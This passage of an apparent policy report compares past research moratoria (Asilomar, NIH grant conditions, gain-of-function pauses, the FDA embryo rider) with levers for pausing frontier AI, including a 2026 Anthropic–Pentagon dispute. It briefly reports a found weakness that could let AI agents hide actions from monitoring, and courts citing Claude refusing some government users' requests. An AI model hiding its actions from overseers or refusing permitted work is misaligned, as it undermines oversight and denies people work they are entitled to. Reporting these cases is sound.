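Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, ETV Bharat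 reported that month.

Governments were less receptive. Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", and China Daily, a state newspaper, compared the plan to a club whose rules were written before its guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

On 29 September, however, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. He called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. None of the reported terms would by itself stop a training run.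 An auditor could still make it easier to check whether companies keep a later promise to stop. The signatories also include Meta, whose chief executive had doubted the need for a slowdown.

### The antitrust obstacle

Scientists in 1974 could agree to stop an experiment without worrying about competition law. AI companies sell rival products, so they have to consider section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against cartels, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of their effect. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

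A pact to slow AI development could fall into the harsher category. According to Holland & Knight, a court might see it as an output restriction, an agreement to limit the quantity, quality or pace of production. If the court decided that the pact's only purpose was to restrict output, a safety justification would probably not save it. The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), which the firm cites. The society had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering work.

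Companies would face less antitrust risk if they did safety research together but each set its own timetable. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research, though Holland & Knight consider the protection only partial. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, cites a comparable European precedent. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to limit competition over technology that cleans diesel exhaust.

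Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services filed the first American lawsuit, suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claim that the executives' public replies on 12 September were part of an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. Expressions of support on social media are weak evidence of an agreement, so the claim may well fail. A signed pact to limit training would give future plaintiffs a much stronger case.

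The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, and Holland & Knight notes that antitrust law does not stop a company from admitting evaluators. Altman similarly said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. The legal risk is therefore a good reason for companies to avoid a joint limit on training, but it does not justify doing nothing.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration suspected them of trying to keep competitors out. The Defense Production Act offers antitrust protection for some government-sponsored agreements, but that too would need the administration's cooperation.

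### Which of the Asilomar pressures are present

Staff opinion is probably the strongest pressure on these companies. Frontier developers compete for a limited number of researchers, and Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He claims that rivals then take more interest in those practices. Employees can also embarrass a company by leaving, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning about AI. But departures can also weaken the pressure, because people who leave no longer have a say in what the company trains. Several people who had led safety work at OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had left by August.

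Companies care about their reputations with customers and the public, as biologists cared about theirs with colleagues. Fear of regulation works differently now than it did at Asilomar, where scientists worried that legislators would write the rules if they didn't. In 2026 the president opposed binding rules, while Amodei and Altman were asking for federal ones, partly because a law would also restrain their competitors.

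AI companies lack a common funder like the NIH, and they don't depend on rivals for materials or on publication for rewards. The biologists had also agreed to pause two defined types of experiment and set a date to meet again. The companies have agreed that the pace should be slower, but not on how much slower or who would measure it.

### The six tests applied to company pauses

A company's pause applies only to its own work. OpenAI's decision in September did nothing to stop Google, Meta or a Chinese developer, and the accord doesn't cover any Chinese companies.

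Outsiders also learn about a pause when the company chooses to tell them. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on its statements would have thought the pause was continuing. Embedded evaluators could fix this if they could report freely, and Anthropic has begun working with some. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) shows why they are needed. METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

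Training goes ahead unless the company stops it. OpenAI now has one narrow exception. If its monitoring system raises a top-priority alert about an agent, and staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

A company that breaks its own promise to pause risks mainly criticism and resignations. Some state laws hold a developer to the safety plan it publishes, but the developer writes the plan and can revise it. A pause is also easy to get around, since a company that has promised only to stop RL on its newest models can continue pretraining, run smaller experiments or work on an older model.

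OpenAI's two fixed pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, while influenza researchers paused their H5N1 experiments for a year. Anthropic's delay is longer than either of OpenAI's, but the company could move its January start earlier without outside permission.

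## Conditions on federal research money

The AI companies that paused in 2026 could restart whenever they chose. A university that takes federal research money has less freedom, because the government can attach rules to a grant and withhold the money if the university breaks them. The NIH has governed recombinant DNA research this way since June 1976, and the government has since used grants to stop some virus experiments.

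### How a grant condition works

The NIH usually makes its awards to a university or hospital rather than to the individual scientist, so the institution is responsible for what happens in its laboratories. The NIH Guidelines require it to set up a biosafety committee, which checks whether each planned experiment has suitable containment. Riskier experiments can't start until the committee approves them, and a few of these also need approval from the NIH. In a comparison of its present and proposed rules, the NIH (2026) describes the Guidelines as a "term and condition of award". Institutions must register their committees with the agency and report significant accidents and violations within 30 days, or immediately after certain exposures to dangerous material.

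If an institution doesn't comply, the NIH can suspend or end funding for the project and for other recombinant DNA research there. It can also require NIH approval for every such project at the institution. Other laboratories at the institution can therefore lose their grants because one was careless, which gives them a reason to care what it does.

The NIH released the first version of the Guidelines on 23 June 1976. They applied from that day to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors, and the NIH expected other laboratories to adopt them (NIH, 1976). Researchers had to combine physical containment, which ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms, with biological containment, which meant weakened bacteria and plasmids unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. They could use a plasmid only after the NIH had certified it, and by January 1977 it had certified just two for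 work with mammalian DNA. The Guidelines also temporarily banned some experiments, including any deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment.

In August 2026 the agency proposed to replace the Guidelines with a policy that would cover many more hazards, including unmodified germs that cause human disease. The NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) gave the public until 19 October to respond. An official of each institution would have to sign an assurance of compliance, which would need NIH approval and last four years. Institutions would also have to post their incident reports on a public website. Outsiders currently have to request these reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The draft would also loosen some rules, for example by letting a single committee member approve some kinds of low-risk research.

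### Enforcement at UCSF, Harvard and UCLA

In early 1977 several laboratories were racing to clone the insulin gene by inserting it into bacteria that would copy it. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), wanted to use a new plasmid, pBR322, as his vector, the DNA that carries a gene into the bacteria. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a federal bioethics commission, the NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved pBR322 in mid-January but wanted more safety data before the director certified it. Ullrich heard the news through two telephone calls and started work, apparently without understanding that approval was different from certification.

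By 4 February Ullrich knew that the NIH had not certified the plasmid, but the work continued. On 2 March he confirmed that he had the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned. His department's chair, William Rutter, discussed the matter with the NIH's deputy director, and on 19 March Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. He repeated the work with another plasmid after the NIH certified it in April. Cook-Deegan describes this second plasmid as technically inferior and less safe.

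Rutter and a colleague announced the result in May without mentioning the breach, which became public only when *Science* reported it on 30 September. The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that scientists were asking how UCSF had finished so quickly when a Harvard group was taking much longer over similar experiments. The Senate held a hearing in November. The investigations at UCSF and the NIH ended in "no further action".

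The NIH was poorly placed to police anyone. Its recombinant DNA office had a head and one staff member, and they usually kept no record of telephone calls. Fredrickson, then the agency's director, was also determined that the NIH should not act like a regulator.

The breach came up again in a patent case between the university and the drug company Eli Lilly. In 1995 a federal judge questioned the findings of the 1977 investigations and held the insulin patent unenforceable, partly because of how the university had described its work. An appeals court reversed the unenforceability ruling in 1997 but agreed, on other grounds, that the disputed patent claims were invalid.

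Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, cites the UCSF case as a reason to doubt that anyone effectively regulated the technology. That may be too harsh, because the Guidelines had some influence on the laboratory. Ullrich destroyed his clones and started again in the middle of a race. But the Guidelines did not produce a prompt public report or a penalty.

Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, who openly regarded the dangers of recombinant DNA as imaginary, fared worse. His grants for recombinant DNA research stopped for five months after an environmental group discovered that the NIH had no signed agreement on file for his experiments. Investigators eventually concluded that his laboratory had complied with the Guidelines and that he, Harvard and the NIH shared the blame for the confusion over paperwork. An agency can withhold money quickly, before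 proving a violation, which makes a funding condition stronger than the UCSF case alone would suggest.

The NIH did punish Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In July 1980 he treated two patients with thalassemia, an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He removed some of their cells, exposed them to recombinant DNA and returned them to the patients. He had promised both patients and the Israeli hospital that he would not use recombinant DNA. UCLA's committee on human experiments had been considering his proposal for 14 months, and rejected it the day after he finished treating the patient in Italy.

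Federal rules still applied to Cline's work abroad. The Guidelines covered molecules that researchers had made with federal money, and UCLA had signed an agreement that applied federal rules on human experiments to its researchers wherever they worked and whoever paid. After rumours reached the NIH, its bioethicist telephoned Cline, who denied having done the experiments. The *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October.

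Cline resigned as chair of his department. The NIH ended several of his grants early, and for three years he had to attach the investigators' report to applications for NIH money and to proposals for human or recombinant DNA research. These sanctions were serious for someone who depended on grants, but they came after he had treated both patients and would have meant little to a doctor who could fund his own research.

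### Private laboratories

The NIH had no such hold over a company that took no grants. Privately funded work at a university could also escape its oversight. In 1977 Herbert Boyer's group at UCSF made bacteria produce somatostatin, a small hormone, but nobody sent the NIH the usual agreement for the experiment. Rutter told Fredrickson this was because Genentech, the company Boyer had co-founded, had paid for the work. In 1978 the NIH closed this gap by revising the Guidelines to cover all recombinant DNA research at any institution that took NIH money for such research. The revised Guidelines still did not cover Genentech's own laboratories.

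Congress could have covered companies by passing a law. Members had introduced two bills by March 1977, and 14 more followed over the next few years. Cook-Deegan recalls that people in Washington at the time assumed a law would pass and were arguing about what it would contain. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission to regulate the research, whether publicly or privately funded. He withdrew his support for it in September 1977, and by the end of 1978 the other bills had stalled as well.

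Cook-Deegan gives several reasons why Congress did not legislate. The NIH's advisory committee was operating and had added non-scientists. Researchers increasingly thought an accidental epidemic was unlikely, partly because they had found that organisms exchange genes in nature. The cloning of the insulin and growth hormone genes had also drawn attention to the research's benefits, and biologists lobbied hard against legislation. He thinks news of the UCSF breach might have changed the outcome if it had come out in spring 1977, when Congress was considering strict bills. The laboratory's silence may therefore have helped keep private companies free of federal rules.

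From 1980 the NIH offered companies a voluntary scheme. They could register their biosafety committees and submit projects for review, and the agency would protect their trade secrets. Taking part could reassure neighbours and might help keep Congress from returning to the subject, but companies had no grant to lose by staying out.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, extended the NIH Guidelines to private laboratories through a city ordinance. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for higher-risk recombinant DNA work, which alarmed the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. The city council imposed a moratorium on this work and asked a board of residents to study it. The board recommended that the research go ahead with safeguards. In February 1977 the council ended the moratorium and passed an ordinance that made the Guidelines, with some local additions, binding on everyone who did recombinant DNA research in the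 city.

Cambridge didn't fund any of the laboratories, but it had ordinary local powers to protect public health. In 1981, as the biotechnology company Biogen prepared to move in, the city council revised the ordinance to deal with commercial work and required permits. Biogen could have chosen a town with no such rules but came anyway. It may have preferred settled rules to the risk of another moratorium.

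A government that refuses to fund research can also lose the influence it already has over that research. After 1980, federal regulations barred funding for research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF) unless an ethics board had reviewed it, but the board no longer existed. Private centres continued the research with patients' fees and donations. Cook-Deegan recounts that in 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the government had given up its most direct way of influencing the field. The government can shape research it pays for by setting conditions, but once it withdraws the money completely, a researcher who finds another funder has little reason to follow them.

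### The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger abilities. On 17 October 2014 the White House announced a pause in new federal funding for some of these experiments on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause covered projects that could reasonably be expected to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. Testing of naturally occurring viruses could continue unless it was likely to have the same effect.

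The White House also encouraged people already doing such work to pause voluntarily, whether or not they had federal money. Privately funded researchers did not have to reply or report what they were doing, so the government could not reliably tell whether they had stopped.

The head of a funding agency could make an exception for research urgently needed to protect public health or national security. Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, told reporters in December 2017 that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that the agency had later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Ordinary laboratory mice do not catch MERS, so researchers who wanted to test treatments in mice had to adapt either the mouse or the virus. The exceptions made the pause easier to sustain, but they also allowed nearly half the stopped projects to resume before it ended.

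The pause lasted 38 months, much longer than the scientists' own pauses of 1974 and 2012. The NIH lifted it on 19 December 2017, and its parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services, replaced the pause with case-by-case review, which also applied to federal money. A panel would weigh the risks and benefits of proposed work on enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic before the department decided whether to fund it.

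### Executive Order 14292 and the 2026 policy

The government wrote a stricter version of these rules in 2024, but it never took effect. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 version within 120 days.

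In the meantime, agencies had to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research". The White House order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), applies this term to research on any infectious agent or toxin, far more than the three viruses covered in 2014. The term covers work that could have significant consequences for society and that aims at or achieves one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, making it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one.

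On 18 June the NIH told institutions to review their projects by the end of the month and report any that met the definition (Elliott, 2025). Reason (2025) noted in September that the deadlines for the wider replacement policy had passed without its release, and found signs that the NIH was still funding risky work on viruses. The policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research. If a project could produce one of the listed outcomes, the researchers' institution must assess it and an independent federal body must then review it before an agency can fund it. Scientists who apply for money must declare in writing whether their work falls within these categories. The review body may check up to 25% of the declarations that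 deny it, so a false denial has a fair chance of going unnoticed.

The penalties are heavier than anything the NIH imposed on Cline. An agency can revoke current funding immediately and bar a scientist or institution from federal life sciences money for up to five years. The order also requires grant recipients to agree that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That term comes from the False Claims Act, which can make anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money liable for three times the government's loss. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) lists this liability among the main risks for institutions. The Act also provides another way to discover breaches, because an employee with inside knowledge can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money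 recovered.

Federal funding conditions only partly cover privately funded research. An institution that takes federal life sciences money must examine all its life sciences research and report any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function work done with other funds. The policy counts companies as institutions, so even one grant can subject a company's own projects to the reporting rule. But the policy only "strongly encouraged" these institutions to develop procedures for preventing and stopping such research. One clause of the order goes further, requiring recipients to certify that they do not conduct or fund certain dangerous research, though the wording doesn't make fully clear whether that applies only to research abroad.

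If a laboratory takes no federal money, the government can only urge it to adopt similar oversight and warn that refusing may affect its chances of funding later. The order gave officials 180 days, until 1 November 2025, to develop and implement a strategy for research done without federal money, and to propose legislation where they lacked authority. The 2026 policy, written more than eight months after that deadline, states in a footnote that stopping this research by all US entities would require a new statute, and it leaves the options to a working group.

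The policy also exempts purely computational biology unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. A group of agencies is to monitor developments involving both biology and AI.

Federal funding for suspected projects remained on hold after the policy came out. The NIH told researchers in a notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that these projects would stay paused until it had set its own requirements. Agencies had until 18 October to establish the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. A temporary suspension can last more than a year just because officials have not finished writing the rules that will replace it.

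### How a budget rider stops private embryo editing

Congress has found a way to use public money to stop private research. Anyone in the United States who wants to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to run a trial. Normally, a trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects.

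In December 2015 Congress attached a provision, called a rider, to the FDA's annual spending bill. The rider forbids the agency to spend money on acknowledging applications for research that involves intentionally creating or altering a human embryo to include a heritable genetic change. It also treats any such application as if the FDA had never received it. If Congress had only stopped the agency from reviewing applications, a trial could have begun after 30 days without a response from the FDA. Under the rider the 30 days never start, so the trial remains unlawful.

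The permission requirement is the main restraint here, as an earlier episode shows. In the late 1990s some private fertility clinics injected material from a donor's egg into a patient's egg, which could give the child a small amount of the donor's DNA. Federal limits on funding embryo research did not affect these clinics. In 2001 the FDA notified clinics by letter that they needed its permission to continue, and American clinics largely abandoned the technique.

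The rider does not stop people from going abroad. John Zhang, a New York doctor, combined genetic material from two parents and an egg donor to avoid an inherited disease. His team created the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico, and a boy was born in 2016. The FDA later warned Zhang to stop marketing the technique in the United States. The rider also does not restrict laboratory research if nobody intends to start a pregnancy.

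The rider is part of an annual budget, so it lapses unless Congress renews it. Congress has renewed it repeatedly, though in 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft and the full committee put it back. A similar rider would not stop an AI company from training a model, because the company does not need an agency's permission.

### The six tests for grants, city rules and the FDA rider

| Test | NIH grant conditions | Cambridge ordinance | FDA rider |
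|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Institutions that take the money | All recombinant DNA laboratories in the city | Anyone in the US who wants to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo |
| Visibility | Researchers' declarations, local committees, incident reports | Local oversight, with permits for companies from 1981 | Poor if a clinic acts in secret |
| Default | Riskier experiments wait for approval | Work must follow the city's rules | The trial is unlawful, and the FDA cannot accept an application |
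| Penalty | Loss of grants, and possible fraud claims under the 2026 policy | Local enforcement | FDA enforcement for running a trial without permission |
| Ways around | Private money | Another town | Another country |
| Staying power | The agency or president can change the rules | The city council can change them | Congress must renew it each year |

Grant conditions can last for decades and still become much weaker. In January 1980 the NIH let many researchers who used the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* notify only their local committee, without sending the agency details of their experiments. About 80% of recombinant DNA studies used that strain, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). The NIH lowered its containment requirements again that November, and in July 1981 its advisory committee voted to exempt research with the strain. Relaxing the rules was probably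 sensible, because scientists had good reasons to think the early fears were exaggerated. But the changes took no vote in Congress, and an agency could relax a rule just as easily for worse reasons.

The main obstacle to restricting frontier AI through conditions on federal research grants is that the conditions would bind university groups, which seldom have enough computing power to train a frontier model. The government has some influence over AI companies as a customer, but a company that loses a federal contract can still train its next model with other customers' money.

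## Federal contracts as leverage over AI companies

The government can attach conditions to what it buys as well as to what it funds. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Defense Department contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". A developer that wanted the military's business had to agree, much as a university has to accept the NIH's safety rules to get a grant. Anthropic refused, and the dispute that followed is the best evidence so far of what federal purchasing can make a frontier developer do.

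### What a defence contract is worth to a developer

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Google, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI) received agreements with the same maximum that summer. The companies may get much less than the maximum. The shares below assume, generously, that Anthropic received the whole $200 million in one year.

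| Anthropic's revenue | Amount | $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | $4.6 billion | 4.3% |
| Annualised rate in February 2026, by the company's account | $14 billion | 1.4% |
| Annualised rate in May 2026, by the company's account | Over $47 billion | About 0.4% |
| January–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | 0.6% |

By May 2026, the contract was worth about a tenth as much relative to Anthropic's sales as in the year the company signed it. At the May rate, Anthropic sold $200 million of services, the contract's ceiling, in less than two days. The same ceiling equals 1.5% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. A university laboratory that lost its NIH grants might have to close, but neither company would need to cancel a training run over a loss of this size.

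The government has influence beyond the direct contract. Other agencies also bought Claude, and defence contractors had built it into products they sold to the government.

### What each side wanted

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military work had always prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets without a person making the decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

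Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that existing law did not account for how much AI could do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The Pentagon's supporters thought a company should not be making these decisions at all. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepted that a supplier may criticise the government or turn down its business, but argued that it cannot become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, made a more practical argument on CNBC in November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the department's suppliers include weapons developers, who can't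 rely on a model whose terms rule out developing weapons.

The government could have declined to buy a product that came with restrictions, and the company could have refused to sell one without them. The litigation was mostly about what else the government could do to a company that refused.

### From a lost contract to a blacklist

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

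Anthropic refused again. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic, even if that business had nothing to do with defence. Several agencies cut off access to Claude that day, and others followed within a week.

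Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two procurement laws. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "we are very close here".

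### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under one of the laws to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
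| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" covered information technology |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Position in November 2026 | Designation permanently blocked | Designation in force, rehearing request pending |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, which is very different from openly insisting on contract terms. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the department and its contractors test each new version before using it. Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He had not explained why milder measures would fail, and Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had supplied the risk assessment instead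 of the under secretary for intelligence.

Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. But Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

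In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit read section 4713 much more broadly. In their view, a company can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, and Anthropic did so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. They noted that Claude had sometimes refused government users' requests, and that there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported that they thought the department could reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

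That worry is reasonable for a system that has to work in combat, but the evidence for it was thin. The refusals the government cited in California happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve them. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, argued that Congress was concerned with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

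The two statutes are worded differently, so both courts could be right about the designations, but their findings on motive are harder to reconcile. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the D.C. majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term. The majority's reading gives officials wide discretion, since other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the Pentagon has not blacklisted OpenAI.

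National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the section 4713 designation as binding for now. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Whether the restriction extends to a contractor's general office work depends on the case, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Lin's injunction still blocks the wider measures.

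On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What the pressure obtained

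Officials used federal contracts to pressure Anthropic to loosen its restrictions. They did not ask it to postpone a training run or train more cautiously, so the dispute is only indirect evidence about a moratorium.

Even for its actual purpose, this leverage had mixed results. Anthropic apparently gave up most of its restrictions in ordinary bargaining, before Hegseth's ultimatum. The threats and the designation did not get the company to drop the other two, and Michael was still complaining about them on television in November, nearly nine months later.

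A government that wanted a pause could require its AI suppliers to stop training models above a certain size. A developer that considered its next model essential would probably give up the contract instead. The government could then try to designate the company under section 4713. That law only lets agencies keep a supplier's products out of their own systems and out of the work contractors do for them, so the company could lawfully continue training.

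The government also hurts itself when it cuts off a supplier it relies on. The NIH could suspend a biologist's grant without losing a tool it needed immediately. But the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker. In April, news reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding weaknesses in software.

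### Fear among customers and suppliers

Anthropic had more to lose from other customers' reactions than from the Pentagon contract. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about the government's actions. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, even though the FDA is not a defence agency.

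Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the contract's ceiling. Anthropic had good reason to estimate high because it was asking for an injunction, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government had not rebutted the figures.

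Anthropic's business grew quickly anyway. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about seven times its revenue for all of 2025, and its public share sale went ahead in November while the section 4713 designation was in force. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that designation in April, it called the danger a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. However, Lin had temporarily blocked the broadest measures on 26 March, less than a month after Hegseth announced them, and nobody knows how many customers would have left if she hadn't.

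Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic could have done far more damage. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all sell to the military and have large contracts with Anthropic. If the ban had survived, they would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and Anthropic might have lost much of the computing power it needs for training. Of all the measures the government tried, this came closest to being able to stop a training run, but it was also the one the government's lawyers could not defend.

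With the ban blocked, SpaceX agreed in May to rent Anthropic the entire capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with over 220,000 Nvidia chips. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that the initial lock-in periods of their agreements end in January and March 2027, after which either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. A supplier that feared losing military work could therefore withdraw without breaking its contract, even if the government had no power to order it to.

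### Federal land, loans and power

Conditions on the infrastructure behind AI would probably give the government more leverage than conditions on its purchases, because a developer can replace a lost customer much faster than a data centre. One month of computing from SpaceXAI will cost Anthropic over 15 times the ceiling of its two-year Pentagon agreement. If the government leased out the land for a data centre, guaranteed its loans or supplied its electricity, it could make compliance with a moratorium a condition of that support.

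These conditions would still bind only projects that used federal help. A company with Anthropic's cash could build on private land and generate its own power, though this might take longer and cost more. In Memphis, for example, the local utility buys its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, but xAI also ran gas turbines at Colossus. The government would also have to write the conditions in before signing, while the developer still needed its agreement.

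### The six tests applied to federal purchasing

Conditions on federal purchases affect only companies that want federal business, and those companies can still refuse the terms. The conditions do not affect Chinese developers or American developers that sell only to private customers.

The government can inspect what it buys. The Pentagon tests a new Claude model before using it, but by then the training run is over. A contract could require a developer to report its training runs in advance, though this would bind only developers that signed.

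Training is lawful without a federal contract, so *default* is the weakest point.

The severity of the penalty depends on how other companies react. Losing $200 million would barely affect a frontier developer, while losing its cloud suppliers could stop it from training. The government can lawfully impose the $200 million loss, but it conceded that no statute authorized the ban that might have caused the loss of suppliers.

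A developer that loses federal work can turn to private customers, as Anthropic did, and its investors can cover the shortfall in the meantime.

Hegseth announced the contractor ban in a social media post, and a judge blocked it 27 days later. The section 4713 designation has lasted longer, but the department could presumably withdraw it once the two sides agreed on a contract.

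## Reactor licensing

An electricity company that paid for a whole reactor itself still needed a licence by law to start it up, whereas an AI developer that loses its federal contracts can escape control by finding other money. Berg and his co-signers had to persuade people to stop, and the NIH could act only against laboratories it funded, but the nuclear regulator could keep any new reactor idle by not deciding on its licence. This made licensing the strongest of the three levers behind past moratoria.

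### What the Atomic Energy Act forbids

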